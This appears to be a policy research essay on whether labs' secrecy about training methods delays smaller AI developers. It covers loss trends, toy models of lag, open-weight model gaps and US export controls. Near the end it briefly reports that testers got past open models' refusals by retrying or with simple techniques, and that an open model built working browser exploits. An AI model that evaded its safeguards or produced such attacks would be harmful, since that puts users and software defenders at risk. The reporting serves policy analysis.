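Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss results in METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

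Adding compute normally lowers the loss by less each time, so a sudden acceleration may mean that OpenAI has made large training advances it has not published. But as Raschka points out, the chart does not give the compute used for each model, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether better methods or bigger runs caused the acceleration.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic account. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it solved those problems, combined two years of ordinary research in a single model, and then used the extra compute that it had accumulated in the meantime. On this account the fast improvement is partly catching up, and might not last. It still involves two years of research that OpenAI had mostly kept to itself, so both explanations leave room for withheld methods. They differ over whether OpenAI is now discovering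 such methods faster.

The measurement may also be misleading. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text and changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

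Two broad indices of capability do not show an acceleration to match the faster fall in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report on a METR note of 5 December. METR hypothesizes that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer answers. If the indices are right, whatever OpenAI discovered about pretraining has so far been less useful in practice than the loss figures suggest.

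OpenAI made most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 through reasoning and other training after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that the pretraining loss hardly changed over that period of almost three years, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes that this measure misses gains from later training. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve, published in reply to OpenAI's. Both companies have become more open about how well their models learn, but the loss curves do not explain how to train such models.

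### A simple model of the delay

A short calculation, devised here for illustration and not taken from any of the studies above, shows how the withheld share and the lag combine. Suppose that efficiency at the labs improves at a steady rate g on a logarithmic scale, so that each year multiplies it by the same factor. Outsiders get a share 1 − s of this progress at once, and the withheld share s after a lag L. After t years, the gains on the logarithmic scale are

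labs: g × t

outsiders: (1 − s) × g × t + s × g × (t − L) = g × (t − s × L)

Outsiders therefore reach any given capability s × L later than they would if the labs published everything. If half of progress comes from methods the labs keep secret for a year, the delay is six months.

If the withheld share never leaks, outsiders gain only (1 − s) × g a year. Progress that would have taken them T years then takes

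T ÷ (1 − s)

If labs permanently withhold half of their methods, every delay doubles. The next table gives the delay in months for several cases, and the last column gives the delay if nothing leaks.

| Share withheld | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 12 months | Lag of 24 months | Never leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 3 | 6 | wait × 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 6 | 12 | wait × 2 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 9 | 18 | wait × 4 |

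Withholding a share of efficiency progress temporarily delays other developers by a fixed number of months, while withholding it permanently delays them more the further away a capability is. Suppose a developer's budget covers a hundredth of the compute that a capability requires today, and efficiency improves tenfold a year. If the labs publish everything, the developer waits two years. If they withhold half of the progress for a year, the wait is two and a half years, and if they withhold that half forever, it is four years.

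The model holds the developer's budget and the price of computing constant, but chips improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and a lab's secrecy doesn't stop that. If algorithms improve threefold a year and labs withhold half of that progress for a year, better chips cut the delay from six months to just under five. If the secrets never leak, secrecy makes the wait 1.7 times as long instead of twice as long.

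It also assumes that secrecy has already lasted at least as long as the lag. A lab that becomes secretive today can only slightly delay a capability that outsiders have nearly reached. If outsiders were three months away and half of new progress stopped getting to them, they would need six months, so the delay would be three months.

The formula also assumes that public and secret methods work independently. The delay can approach the whole lag if a public method is useless without one secret setting, and it nearly disappears if a public method does almost the same job as a secret one. The formula further assumes that every developer gets the same benefit from a method, but many benefits grow with the size of the training run (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

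Labs learn from each other's published work, so if they all stopped publishing, they might slow one another's progress as well as everyone else's. The model leaves this out, so it may understate the effect of an industry-wide change in publishing.

### How long secrets last

Reasoning models are the best-documented recent case of a major lab secret. OpenAI had an early version of the method, known as Q*, by November 2023 at the latest, and released o1 in September 2024, according to Buck and Anders. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about 14 months after OpenAI had the early version but only four months after o1's release. If half of all progress took 14 months to reach outsiders, they would be about seven months behind. To delay outsiders by a full year, labs would have to withhold 86% of progress for 14 months.

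DeepSeek is an unusually capable outsider, and others may have taken longer to get the full benefit. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have caused both changes. If so, Anthropic, a rich lab with excellent researchers, needed about a year longer than OpenAI to make good use of an idea whose existence was public. The more common explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that AI agents had begun to speed up its research.

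Buck's crystal ball also gives a rough estimate of the delay, since it compares everything an insider knows with what outsiders will learn later. If half of progress is secret, a 2.5-month advantage implies an average lag of five months. This is much shorter than the lag for reasoning, which is plausible because most secrets are less important than reasoning and labs have less reason to guard them.

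A small developer may also have to wait for someone to package a method after it leaks. Packaging took three months for DeepSeek's communication library and nine months or more for Google's expert parallelism. Developers face the same wait for methods that were never secret, so it adds to their total delay but not to the delay caused by secrecy.

### What could shorten the lag

Researchers carry secrets out of labs when they change jobs, and some share them while still employed. Researchers move from companies such as OpenAI to smaller ones such as Mistral, though the reverse is also common. Buck reports that researchers outside the safety field occasionally volunteer what seems to be important proprietary information, and that employees of one lab often share good gossip about another.

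Labs can divide information internally so that few people know the whole recipe, but researchers who don't know about one another's results may then repeat the same work. The approach also works imperfectly. Buck estimates that an ordinary technical employee still knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-informed outsider doesn't.

Outsiders can also reinvent a method, especially once they know it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had shown it was possible. A lab that announces an impressive model therefore encourages rivals by revealing that its method works. OpenAI's loss chart may similarly assure rivals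 that pretraining can still bring large gains.

Some methods seem to occur to several groups at about the same time. People at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew that developers were training overly large models on too little text before DeepMind published the finding in 2022. Keeping it secret would not have protected a lead over those two labs, but it could have delayed universities and start-ups, which had not run such experiments.

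AI agents that write code could shorten the search further. In July, METR (2026) reported two estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity: about fourfold from an Anthropic document and about twofold from METR's own work. Both are self-reported, and their sources advised caution. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an individual researcher's output has at least doubled. But more code does not translate directly into more discoveries.

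Data mixtures may be especially easy for agents to rediscover. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past improvements in data could have come from trying different choices and measuring the results, and Patel and Han repeat this point. Patel and Han's largest runs, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, would each take about three hours on a B300 at 40% utilisation and cost about $12 at a hypothetical price of $4 an hour. An agent could run hundreds of such tests for a few thousand dollars. However, the best choice for a tiny model might not be the best for a large one, and a developer would need much more compute to check.

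The labs have agents too, usually better ones, and far more chips to test ideas on. If AI speeds up their research, outsiders could fall further behind in efficiency even if the lag in months stays the same. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a six-month delay leaves an outsider needing 1.7 times as much compute as a lab for the same result. The figure is 3.2 at tenfold a year and 7.7 at sixtyfold. Buck and Anders expect the leading lab to become more secretive if its AI systems put it well ahead, because it would feel less pressure to release its newest models. Outsiders could then no longer learn from those models' answers either.

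## Who gains when a method is public

When a vendor publishes a training method, small developers can train better models for the same money, but so can OpenAI, which has far more to spend. How much publication helps a small developer therefore depends on whether it wants to overtake the labs or only to build something they built a year or two earlier.

### The access effect and the performance effect

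Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance p as a function of the money i invested in computing power:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The function fₕ converts dollars into operations and depends on the price and speed of chips. The function fₐ converts operations into performance and depends on algorithms. As both improve over time, the curve of performance against investment shifts. The shift left means a developer can reach a given level of performance for less money (the access effect), and the shift up means a developer can get more performance from a fixed budget (the performance effect).

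The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Language models have followed a similar course. GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in March 2023, after an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 in December 2025 with about a fifth of that compute.

Pilz and colleagues follow three kinds of developer as efficiency improves: one that spends heavily to advance the frontier, one with a moderate budget, and one with very little money, such as an academic group. The table illustrates their example with invented numbers. The budgets are $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000, a model with some capability X costs $10 billion to train today, and efficiency improves tenfold a year.

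| Time | Cost of a model with X | Who can afford it | Largest budget ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10 billion | nobody | 0.1 |
| After 1 year | $1 billion | the largest developer | 1 |
| After 3 years | $10 million | the two larger developers | 100 |
| After 5 years | $100,000 | all three | 10,000 |

Every developer has X within five years, but the largest stays ahead throughout. By the time the smallest trains a model with X, the largest can use 10,000 times the effective compute that X requires, and has presumably found capabilities that no other developer has.

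The example assumes that budgets stay constant, but leading labs have raised theirs much faster than anyone else, which widens their lead. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that training cost about $4.6 million for GPT-3 and up to $100 million for GPT-4. The lead narrows when there is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute has barely improved the leaders' results since, and everyone else has been able to catch up. Even a narrow lead can remain valuable where most of the reward goes to the slightly better system, as in high-speed trading.

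The example also assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. Pilz and colleagues doubt this for two reasons. Large developers attract many of the best researchers, so they often discover algorithmic advances first, and they have become reluctant to share them. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Some of these companies also design chips, which their own teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. Publishing a method gives everyone the same knowledge of it, but small developers still have to get the chips.

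### Who leads, and when a capability becomes affordable

Publishing a method can let small developers afford a capability sooner without changing who leads the field. People who argue about publication often confuse these two questions.

Suppose someone invents a method that makes training three times as efficient. Efficiency is already improving tenfold a year, so the method is worth a little under six months of progress. The table shows how many months the developers in the example, with $1 billion and $10 million, each need to reach X.

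| | Large developer | Small developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the method | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Only the large developer has it | 6 | 36 | 30 |
| The method is public | 6 | 30 | 24 |

The first and last rows show that publication makes both dates earlier by the same amount. Governments and companies still have two years between those dates to prepare, but the period starts and ends sooner. If a lab already uses the method in secret, as in the middle row, publication moves only the small developer's date and shortens the gap by six months. The time available for defence therefore shrinks when a lab's secret leaks, but not when a vendor publishes something new.

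Pilz and colleagues think that developers with the best models could use that time to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even an excellent model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. In such a field, a lead at the frontier offers little protection, and the date when a small developer gets the capability matters most.

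*Two AI Metrics Diverged* similarly distinguishes two kinds of harm. Some harms, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, occur largely once a model passes a fixed threshold. Others depend on how the attacker compares with the defender, including how fast the attacker moves and how well they adapt to the defender's response. An attacker with a two-year-old model may be harmless where speed decides the outcome but still dangerous if they need only one working set of instructions.

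Dangerous capabilities can also come from specialised models that cost far less to train than large general ones. Pilz and colleagues point out that an early version of AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's compute. A university group can already train a specialised biological model with that much compute, whatever the frontier labs publish or conceal.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

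*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that, contrary to the assumption made so far, the most important algorithmic advances did not multiply everyone's compute by the same factor.

An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, a team based at MIT removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the way the model keeps track of word order. Most of them improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, multiplied to 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM because the gains overlapped.

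The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gaps grew. Removing most of the post-2017 improvements made about the same difference at every size, but the gap between the LSTM and the transformer grew. In the paper's revised version, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

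Extended to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, these trends give a total gain of 3,360.

| Innovation | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transformer in place of the LSTM | × 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | × 3.7 |
| Everything else examined | × 2.6 |

The first two account for 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, and both grow with compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, which is smaller than the gain from a decade of chip improvements. The paper concludes that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with a lot of compute more than small ones.

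The extrapolation is long, and few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also included no experiments on data and covered nothing after 2023, which leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning. But the direction of the result is plausible, and if it holds, it counts against the idea that openness puts developers on a more equal footing. Google published the transformer, and DeepMind published a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Everyone could read both papers, but the largest developers gained most from them.

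An invented method shows what scale dependence does. Suppose it multiplies the compute C of a training run by

(C ÷ 10²⁰)^0.1

| Compute used | Multiplier | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.0 | 10²⁰ |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.6 | 1.6 × 10²² |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.0 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |

A lab that uses 10²⁶ FLOP starts with 10,000 times the compute of a developer that uses 10²². Once both adopt the method, the lab's advantage grows to about 25,000-fold. Publication has widened the lead, although the small developer's model has also improved.

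The compute saved in reaching a fixed capability depends on the size of the training run, not on who pays for it. Matching today's frontier used to take 10²⁶ FLOP and now takes 2.8 × 10²⁵, a 72% reduction for any developer who can pay for the rest. A small model that used to need 10²² FLOP now needs 6.6 × 10²¹, a reduction of only 34%. Scale-dependent methods therefore do little for developers who stay small, but they bring large-scale capabilities closer to the next tier of developers, those with a few thousand chips.

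### Why small developers may still catch up

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* shares four authors with the study of algorithmic progress, and its conclusion sounds like the opposite. It compares a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with a "meek" one whose budget never changes. Both benefit from shared improvements in chips, algorithms and data. If those improvements multiply effective compute by a factor s each year, and the frontier developer's growing budget adds a further factor b, the gap between their losses after t years is

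A × (sᵗC₀)^−α − A × ((b × s)ᵗC₀)^−α

C₀ is the compute they start with, and A and α are constants that describe how loss falls as compute grows. Both terms shrink toward zero, so the gap rises for a while and then disappears.

To see how long that could take, suppose that s and b are both 4 and that halving the loss takes 90 times as much compute, the paper's figure for one well-known scaling law. Loss here means only the part of the loss that training can still remove, as a percentage of its starting value.

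| Years | Small developer's loss | Frontier developer's loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 65% | 16 points | 1.2 |
| 3 | 53% | 28% | 25 points | 1.9 |
| 6 | 28% | 7.7% | 20 points | 3.6 |
| 12 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 7 points | 13 |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.02% | 1.4 points | 72 |

Both columns describe the same two models. The small developer's gap widens for about three years and has nearly closed after twenty when measured as a difference, but it widens forever when measured as a ratio.

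The paper proves that the gap eventually closes on any performance measure with an upper limit, such as scores on a test that stops at 100%. Measures without a limit mostly behave like the ratio. An engineer who wants an AI agent to complete an hour's work without mistakes will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, while an engineer who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible will always prefer the expensive one. Similarly, the best chess engines keep improving, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so a person who only wants to beat humans has no use for a better engine.

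Scale-dependent methods do not overturn the result, since they act like faster growth in the frontier developer's budget. The two papers are therefore compatible. Large developers gain more from each advance, but small ones eventually reach any fixed level if some progress remains public. That may take a long time. In the invented example, the gap peaks after three years, roughly the period that many plans for preparing society against dangerous AI cover.

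### What a developer with few chips can use

The benefit of the packaged systems methods also depends on scale. Nvidia's HybridEP, the routine for moving tokens between experts, saved 0.6 milliseconds per exchange when eight H100s shared the experts and 4.6 milliseconds when 64 did. A developer with one server has little traffic to speed up. NVFP4 makes training faster only on Blackwell chips, so a university group with older GPUs doesn't benefit. Even on Blackwell, Nvidia's small Dory model trained just 20% faster.

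Money is the main limit for developers who rent chips. A method that cuts the cost of a training run from $2 million to $1 million matters a great deal to a start-up, but it doesn't help someone with $5,000, who still can't afford the run.

Software that reduces the memory a job needs helps that person most. Besides sharding, such software can use offloading, which moves some of the stored numbers to the server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper but slower to reach. Low-precision fine-tuning starts with a model that someone else has trained, stores its parameters in 4 bits each, keeps them frozen, and trains only a small set of added parameters. The next table gives the GPU memory for each method, based on the 16 bytes per parameter of standard training. It assumes that offloading moves the optimizer's 12 bytes, that the frozen copy takes 4.5 bits per parameter, and that the added parameters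 number 1% of the original ones. Activations would take additional memory.

| Approach | 7-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on one GPU | 112 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Sharding over eight GPUs, memory on each | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Offloading, one GPU | 28 GB | 280 GB |
| Low-precision fine-tuning, one GPU | 5 GB | 51 GB |

Low-precision fine-tuning lets a person with a gaming GPU adapt the smaller model, and someone who rents a single 80 GB chip adapt the larger one. Neither chip needs 4-bit circuits, because the software can convert the stored numbers to 16 bits just before using them.

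Sharding and offloading save memory but not arithmetic, so they make a large training run possible on few chips without making it quick. Fine-tuning also saves arithmetic, because it needs so little text. Adapting the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take one B300 about 13 hours at 40% utilisation, or $52 at the hypothetical $4 an hour. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $7.8 million. Fine-tuning is an option only if somebody has already paid for pretraining and released the model.

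### How far open-weight models are behind

Open-weight developers have been releasing such models a few months after the labs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long each major open model came out after the first closed model on sale that scored as well on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. No open model had beaten it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, so a short lag evidently takes more than access to hardware.

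Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. Two studies look only at hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry.

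| Source | Measure | When | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | general index | December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | general index | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| AISI | hacking | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The lag in hacking may be shrinking, since AISI's earlier measurement was 6 to 10 months, for models released between January and September 2025. The general lag has changed little. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but trends measured over such a short period often don't last.

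All these figures start from the day a closed model went on sale, but labs may have had the capability in private for months before that. The figures also don't isolate the effect of public methods, because some open-weight developers train on closed models' answers. The developers of the leading open models are also well funded, and a group with only a few hundred GPUs could not have trained any of those models.

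These months can still be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 dangerous. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that users had not yet received.

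The closed labs have kept their lead so far. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models. That gap does little to protect people whose browsers are out of date.

### Downloading a model instead of training one

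Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 doesn't need to understand expert parallelism or choose a data mixture. The weights contain the result of every method the developer used, including any it kept secret. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard drive.

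The largest models need more than a desktop computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At 4.5 bits each, the parameters take up about 1.6 terabytes, which requires 20 chips of 80 GB before counting working memory. At $4 per chip-hour, that costs $80 an hour, which a small criminal group could easily afford. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

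People can also pay a company to run an open model for them. In one of AISI's tests, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had, at an estimated $46 per attempt compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. Neither company has to do anything further for such use to continue, since anyone can copy the weights and nobody can recall them.

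A lab that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and improve its filters. With an open model, these safeguards work only if the person running it wants them. AISI notes that users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Its testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time.

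A small group may be unable to use NVFP4 or expert parallelism, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu can, and they give away the models they train. Once one well-equipped developer releases the weights of a model with a new capability, others can get that capability without the hardware needed to train it. A lab's secrecy therefore delays small users mainly by delaying the best open-weight developers, which have thousands of chips and excellent engineers. Public training methods also help small users indirectly, by making it cheaper for those developers to produce the next model.

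Downloaded weights give their owner one level of capability, whereas someone who knows how to train models can build better ones. According to Mozilla, none of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its data. Further training can still improve downloaded weights a good deal. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as saying that every gain over GLM-5.2 came from post-training on the same base model. Zhipu used far more chips than a small group has, but it did not have to pretrain a new model first, and neither would anyone else who started from downloaded weights.

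## Whether governments or vendors could restrict publication

The last premise of the case against relying on secrecy is that governments cannot restrict publication without unacceptable downsides. American law matters most because Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, which release much of the training software, are American companies. It currently controls advanced chips but places almost no restrictions on published training methods.

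### How export law treats knowledge

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and keeps a list of products that need a licence for certain destinations. American products not on the list can still need a licence if they are going to a banned user or will serve a banned purpose (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

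US export rules cover software and technology as well as goods, and they define technology as information needed to develop, make or use a product. A company exports software when it lets people abroad download it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long held that letting them run the software on an American server is not an export, as long as they receive no code (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein).

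eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes from BIS's export rules unclassified technology and software that have been made public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Making them available through a library, an open conference or a public website is enough. Submitting an algorithm or a dataset to a journal also qualifies if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. A separate section excludes technology in patents and published patent applications.

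Publishing a method can therefore take it out of the government's control. If an engineer at a chip company emails the text and code for the company's unpublished training method to a firm on a US blacklist, the company may need a licence. Nobody needs a licence if the company posts the same text and code on a public website, even though the firm can then download them.

The exclusion already has exceptions, so BIS could narrow it further. BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun, even if those files are already on the internet. It could try to write a similar exception for training code, but a gun file has one use, whereas developers can use Megatron-LM to train translation systems and medical models as well as dangerous ones.

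A new exception could also be challenged on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals court sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had challenged the licence requirement for publishing an encryption program. The court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should also weigh what the code can do. A year later a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

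The government would therefore probably find it harder in court to ban a paper that explains expert parallelism in words and equations than to restrict a finished program. None of these cases concerned AI, so the outcome is uncertain.

The export law also requires BIS, before it controls an emerging technology, to consider how far other countries have developed it, whether a control would hurt American development, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. All three factors weigh against controlling training frameworks, since foreign developers have copies and American developers use the same code. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies have imposed so few. Cremean also expects only limited benefits from controls on AI hardware.

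### The short life of the control on model weights

The US government came closest to controlling what labs know in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* estimated that this was roughly twice the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could use an exception if they stored the weights securely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse licences to anyone else.

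The rule exempted open-weight models, along with any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. For example, if one developer published an open model as good as one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, any developer's closed models trained with fewer operations than that would no longer need a licence.

The rule covered weights but not training methods, so a lab could have posted its complete recipe online even if it needed a licence to send the resulting model to a customer abroad.

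Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Open frameworks and engineering support

No American export rule now in force appears to restrict open training frameworks. BIS's newest rule, also from November 2026, covers advanced chips and "associated software and technology", but published code such as Megatron-LM is exempt. The entries for such software also mainly concern developing and producing the chips. It is less clear whether Nvidia's closed libraries are exempt. They are free to download, but the exemption applies only if people may also redistribute the software without restriction.

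Engineering support is easier to control, because the supplier knows whom it is helping. In a May policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that Americans may need a licence to provide "support" for training AI models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. This applies only if they know that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, or deliberately avoid finding out.

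Nvidia's help to DeepSeek in 2024 would probably not have met that test, since even Moolenaar did not claim that Nvidia knew of any military use. The AI Diffusion Rule would have added a weaker safeguard. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), cloud companies that helped customers outside the allied countries train a controlled model were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it. Without the control on model weights, that safeguard no longer applies to any model.

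### What governments control instead

The main American controls are on chips. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in any country. The requirement dates from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Quartz (2026) links the guidance to questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained such chips through operations in places like Malaysia.

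In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips by judging each application for a licence to send them to China separately, instead of normally refusing. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes the conditions. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half of the computing power that the company ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment, and exporters must name intended remote users in China and several other countries. The government also imposed a 25% tariff on the chips.

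One condition bars cloud providers that buy the chips from passing on models trained on them to users the exporter has not disclosed to BIS. Taken literally, this could make it awkward to release such a model openly.

Renting chips abroad remained a way around the controls. BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The Chinese developer of the Kimi models was reportedly looking for chips in Europe less than two weeks before the law changed (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

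The November 2026 rule is meant to close that route by "further aligning" remote access with the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under arms embargoes. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, and BIS counts linked data centres together so that customers can't avoid it by splitting their work among several.

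Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. An H200 scores about 15,800 and a B300 about 54,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s or 220 B300s.

That is still enough to train a good model. At the speed Nvidia's engineers reached on H100s, 760 chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about five months. The rule therefore mainly affects companies that want to train something much larger. A group with a few dozen rented GPUs is below the threshold, and the rule doesn't apply at all to a criminal group based in a country without an arms embargo.

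### How chip access limits the use of a public method

A public method multiplies whatever computing power its user has. If a developer loses three-quarters of its chips, it needs methods four times as efficient to do the same training as before. That takes about 15 months if efficiency triples each year, and about seven if it grows tenfold. Its rivals benefit from the same progress, so returning to its old level does not restore the developer's position relative to them.

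Some methods also require particular chips. A Chinese company limited to H200s gets no extra speed from Nvidia's NVFP4 training recipe, though it can still use DeepSeek's FP8 workaround.

The first reports after the November rule suggest that losing chips matters. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At October's market price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, that sum would buy over 19 million chip-hours, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining about 17 times at 40% utilisation.

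Moonshot now expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company may find other chips. But if the forecast is right, Moonshot's excellent engineers and access to all the public methods can't fully replace the missing hardware.

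Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One source told The Business Times that the model was late partly because American labs had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers, and that the chip rule could delay it into 2027. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If so, better methods made up for some of the shortage.

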